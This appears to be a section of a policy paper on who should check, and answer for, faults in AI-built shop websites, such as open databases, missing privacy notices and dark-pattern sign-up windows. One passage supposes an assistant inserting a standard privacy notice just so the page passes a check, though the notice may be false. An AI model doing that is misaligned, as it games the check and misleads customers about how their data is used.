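The customer database is open to strangers. The host can detect this by requesting the records without logging in, and can keep new tables closed until someone opens them. The app builder should check as well, because it knows which tables hold customer data and which ones the public should be able to read. It should also be held responsible for the failure, since it chose the database and its assistant wrote the access rules. If the host's servers caused the leak, the host should be held responsible instead. Nobody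 in this example profits from the open database, so the main obstacles to checking are cost and haste.

The sign-up form also has no privacy notice. In Chen and colleagues' audit, more than 66% of the membership sign-ups that collected personal information had no privacy policy. A checker can see that the form asks for an email address without a notice, but only the shop knows what it will do with the addresses.

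If the assistant fills the gap with a standard notice, the page will pass the check, but the notice may be false. A promise never to share addresses would be worse than no notice if the shop sends them to an advertising company. The app builder should instead ask the owner how the shop will use the addresses, who will receive them and how long the shop will keep them, and write the notice from the answers. It can also check the notice against any outside services that the code sends data to.

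| Fault | First check | Second check | Party that answers for failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| "3 left in stock" is false | Shop compares the number with its stock | App builder checks that the number comes from stock records | Shop |
| Customers can't close the sign-up window or cancel a membership | App builder tries to leave or cancel | Shop owner tries it on a phone | App builder, unless the owner overrode a clear warning |
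| Strangers can read the customer database | Host requests the records as a stranger would | App builder checks the access rules for each table | App builder, or the host if its own system failed |
| The privacy notice is missing | App builder looks for a notice and asks the owner for the facts | Shop confirms that the notice is true | App builder for publishing without one, shop for a false one |

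The last column lists the party that should have to explain the failure and fix its cause. Customers should still be able to complain to the shop in every case, and the shop can then pass the complaint on.

### A hobbyist with no reviewer

Suppose someone sells homemade mugs through a site built with the same app builder. They can't read code and have no colleague to review it. They can still count their mugs, say how they will use email addresses and try to close a window. But they can't realistically check the database rules, so companies have to do both database checks.

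Holding the hobbyist responsible for the database would create a moral crumple zone. The hobbyist might accept the blame anyway, and Elish warns that people who believe they are at fault may not use their legal rights. For example, a hobbyist who blames themselves for a leak may never ask the app builder to fix it.

The table is less useful if the hobbyist uses a coding assistant and puts the site on a private server. No app builder then tests the site before publication, and nobody else can easily see the database. The best protection left is probably to collect less data. For instance, the hobbyist could take orders through an established marketplace and use the site only to show the mugs.

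### A company that runs its own model

A large retailer might download a model, run it on its own servers, and publish the generated pages through its own system. The model's developer never sees those pages and can't update the retailer's copy of the model. The retailer is also the app builder and host, so every check in the table falls to the retailer.

The retailer has the knowledge and power to do these checks, and probably the money. But it has a conflict of interest, because it would both test the membership window and collect the fees. Thompson's remedy is most useful here. The retailer could give the authority to stop a release to a named person who doesn't report to the head of sales. An outside tester could do the second check, and a legal duty would give the retailer a stronger reason to arrange this.

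A protective system prompt would be a poor substitute. In Chen and colleagues' tests, such prompts had little effect on DeepSeek-V3, which anyone can download. If the retailer had retrained its model to increase sales, the retailer should be responsible for any harmful defaults that the retraining added.

### When each party relies on another

Giving two parties the same duty can make both of them less careful. Calabresi and Hirschoff describe an accident that would cost $100. The person who might cause it could prevent it for $5, and the possible victim could prevent it for $50. Suppose the victim gets no compensation if they could have prevented the accident for less than $100. The person who might cause the accident may then skip the $5 precaution and rely on the victim to spend $50. The accident still doesn't happen, but preventing it costs $45 more than necessary.

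Their example assumes that everyone can foresee what the others will do. In the shop, an app builder might skip its test because its contract makes the owner responsible, while the owner assumes that any page the app builder publishes must be safe, so nobody tries to close the window.

A second check can leave customers worse off. Suppose the app builder and the owner would each catch 80% of bad windows when checking alone, and their mistakes are unrelated. If both stayed that careful, together they would miss 4%. But if each relied on the other and caught only 50%, they would miss 25%, more than the 20% one careful checker would miss.

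Something similar happened with Lovable's exposed projects in 2026, when Lovable and HackerOne each relied on the other and the warnings never reached Lovable's security team.

The second check should stay, because every checker misses something. Where possible, the two parties should have different jobs. For the privacy notice, the app builder checks that it exists and the shop checks that it is true. Where both have to test the same thing, the first party should still be held responsible for its own failure, even if the second also missed the fault.

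Each party also needs to know what the other has not checked. Before publication, an app builder could tell the owner, "We tested that customers can close this window, but we did not check that you have three pairs left."
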